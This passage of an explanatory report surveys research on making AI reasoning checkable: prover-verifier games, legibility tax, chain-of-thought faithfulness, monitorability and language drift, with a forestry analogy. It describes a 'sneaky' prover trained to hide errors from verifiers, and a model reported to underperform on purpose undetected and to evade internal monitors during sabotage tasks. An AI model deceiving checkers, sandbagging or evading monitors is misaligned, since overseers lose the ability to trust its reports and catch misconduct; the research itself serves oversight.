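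R = V′ if the solution fits the role, and R = −V′ if it does not

If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. Suppose four solutions written in the helpful role have scores of 5, 3, 0 and 0, so V′ is 3, 1, −2 and −2. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are 3 and −1. The other two earn −1 even if they are correct, so the prover has to make its correct solutions convincing.

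The sneaky solutions became subtler with training. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then claimed 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and reached 75 with no arithmetic errors.

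The researchers then tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four contractors whose judgments were no better than chance, they had almost 16,000 judgments.

| Version of the prover | Its accuracy | How well people judged its solutions |
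|---|---|---|
| Before this training | Lowest | Well |
| Trained only for correct answers | Highest | With nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained against the verifier | About halfway between | About as well as before training |

The prover trained only for correct answers began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Training against the verifier avoided this but produced fewer correct answers, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the prover trained against the verifier and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

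The size of the verifier matters too. With a verifier ten times smaller than the one in the main experiment, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to understand. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't evaluate solutions at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They caution that different training settings might have given better results.

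People with a 45-second limit are somewhat like a supervisor who can't read a whole design. But the method needs correct answers during training, which few large designs have. The researchers hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but they didn't test this. The method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In a pilot study, ten judges became worse at judging the sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed. Developers could use such a model to create subtle flaws for training critics.

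### Reducing the loss of accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues thought that some of the loss came from using the same text both to find the answer and to justify it. They suggested using a second model to turn the first model's working into a clear justification. Kim and Lee tried this with a "solver", which they trained only for correct answers, and a "translator", which rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer.

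| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and justify | 22.3% |

The solver is still wrong 43% of the time, and a translator that made those answers convincing would be harmful. The training therefore penalizes the translator for writing a convincing solution when the solver's answer is wrong. A supervisor won't know in advance which answers are wrong, so the translator is only as useful to her as this training is effective.

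Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because the single model wasn't allowed to work out the problem before writing its justification.

Another approach rewards reasoning that other models can continue. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a "speaker" model solves a problem, and software cuts off its reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75%. Three "listener" models finish each partial version without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, up to nine points. A matching answer earns a point even if it is wrong, so the researchers train the speaker for correctness separately, without directly training the text of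 its reasoning.

They also tested whether the speaker's explanation mentions a hint that changed its answer. The hint was a sentence such as "I think the answer is A", added to the question. The table shows average changes over four tests for one model, Qwen3-14B, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Changed answers that credit the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' agreement only | −3.2 | +4.1 |
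| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 |
| Both in a single reward | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Each in a separate stage | +1.8 | +2.5 |

Training for each goal separately improved both results, while combining the goals in one reward made both worse. The gains are modest, and one test had only 120 questions. Still, Kim and Lee's translator and this method both suggest that part of the downside of legibility comes from how developers train for it.

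### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The hint test measures whether this text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. This is different from whether the text is readable, meaning that a person or another model can follow it. A model that chose an answer because of a hint could give a clear argument that never mentions the hint, which would be readable but unfaithful. Another model might write a mixture of languages and fragments that nobody else can follow but that it uses to reach its answer.

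*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. Reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know can score zero for legibility but still have full coverage.

If an engineer can check every step of an explanation against the design, it doesn't matter how the generator found the solution. Kirchner and colleagues therefore distinguish a legible solution, which a reader can check for correctness, from an account of how the model reasoned. The faithfulness of that account matters when the supervisor uses it as evidence about the generator itself, for example to judge whether the generator meant to repair a fault or only to pass the tests.

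More accurate models don't necessarily write more useful reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They cut each piece off at many different points, gave small models the part before the cut, and measured how often, on average, the small models could reach the right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its usefulness to the small models was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking near the top for accuracy and first for usefulness.

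Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning was long and repetitive, so a supervisor who asks for the shortest explanation may get one that omits steps a weaker critic needs. The study measured usefulness only on problems that all 12 models solved, so it doesn't show how well weak readers cope with the hardest work.

Training may also make reasoning less readable over time. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. They prove that this training, unlike training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples, places no limit on how far the model's language can move from human language, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

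In experiments with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For two of the models, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. The third model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller think this drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways to solve problems. If they are right, the drift may be worst on the tasks where supervisors most need help.

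Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting the drift limits the reward, and suggest that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable without harming performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model's reasoning for each answer reads exactly like theirs. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 attempts, its drift is about 0.37. If it is wrong once in a million, its drift is 1.06, although its reasoning is just as readable. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as a change of language.

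There is some direct evidence that making a model's reasoning more readable can harm its performance. Sullivan and Koller report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that DeepSeek found that adding a penalty for mixing languages improved readability but harmed performance. They also cite Jose (2025), who removed unreadable passages from models' reasoning and found that performance fell considerably, so those passages evidently helped the models.

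### What monitors can learn from the reasoning

A supervisor who reads a model's reasoning usually wants to detect something specific, such as a mistake or an attempt to cheat. Monitorability is how well a person or a critic can do this, and it depends on the reader as well as the text.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over the contents of its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card,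 where OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But if Astra's reasoning reveals less about misconduct, a supervisor who relies on that reasoning is more likely to miss the misconduct that still occurs. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their chains of thought.

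Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were worried about Astra's use of a "looped Transformer", a design that can run information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people couldn't follow models' reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor.

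Critics can also fail when they have all the information they need. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models act as a jury on other models' analyses of possible security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and a reference answer, and classified each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, its accuracy was 42%, lower than the 53% it would have reached by calling every analysis correct. Across analyses by three models, the jury classified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

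In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that text containing null characters would overflow the space reserved for it, because the function that measures the text stops at the first null character. The argument was clear and the jury accepted it, but it was wrong. The functions that copy the text stop at the same character, so they don't copy more than the program measured. Two human reviewers independently rejected the argument.

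In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added hints from supposed authorities to factual questions. A monitor with access to the reasoning correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answers. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful or even that it helped. A developer who says that reasoning makes a model easier to supervise should test whether a critic catches more problems when it can read the reasoning than when it can't.

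### What a simpler design can lose

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that governments often simplify what they administer so that officials can count and control it, and that this may destroy what made it work. One of his main examples is German forestry from the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to predict how much timber a forest would yield, which was difficult when its trees varied in species and age. So foresters cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, all planted at the same time.

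The new forests were easy to measure, and the first generation of trees grew well, helped by soil that the old forest had built up. Later plantings did worse because foresters had removed much of the variety that kept the soil fertile and limited damage from pests and storms. The villagers also lost plants and firewood that never appeared in the timber accounts.

Scott makes a similar argument about formal rules. Organizations rely on practical knowledge that workers gain from experience and can't fully write down. When workers protest by doing only what the rules require, production can slow down or stop.

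The comparison holds best for designs that have to fit into a setting nobody fully understands, such as a hospital. Suppose the theatre staff know that one surgeon's operations usually run late and that another surgeon can cover at short notice. If the director asks for a program with a few simple scheduling rules, the generator may leave out the exceptions that allow for these differences between surgeons. The program would be easier to check, but the hospitals might cancel more operations. As with the first generation of trees, early results could look good because staff are still correcting the schedule from experience. The losses might appear only after those staff leave.

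The comparison with Scott's examples is weaker for a proof or a calculation with a complete specification. A mathematician can divide a long proof into shorter steps without making the theorem less true. Clear interfaces can also preserve a complicated design, as long as they include its exceptions. The legibility tax in the mathematics experiments also differs from Scott's examples because the researchers could immediately measure the lost accuracy against known answers.

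A supervisor can sometimes avoid the loss from simplifying a design by keeping the complicated version and asking for a simpler explanation of it, much as Kim and Lee keep the solver's answer and translate its working. But if the explanation doesn't mention the allowance for the surgeon who runs late, the director may later approve a change that removes it.
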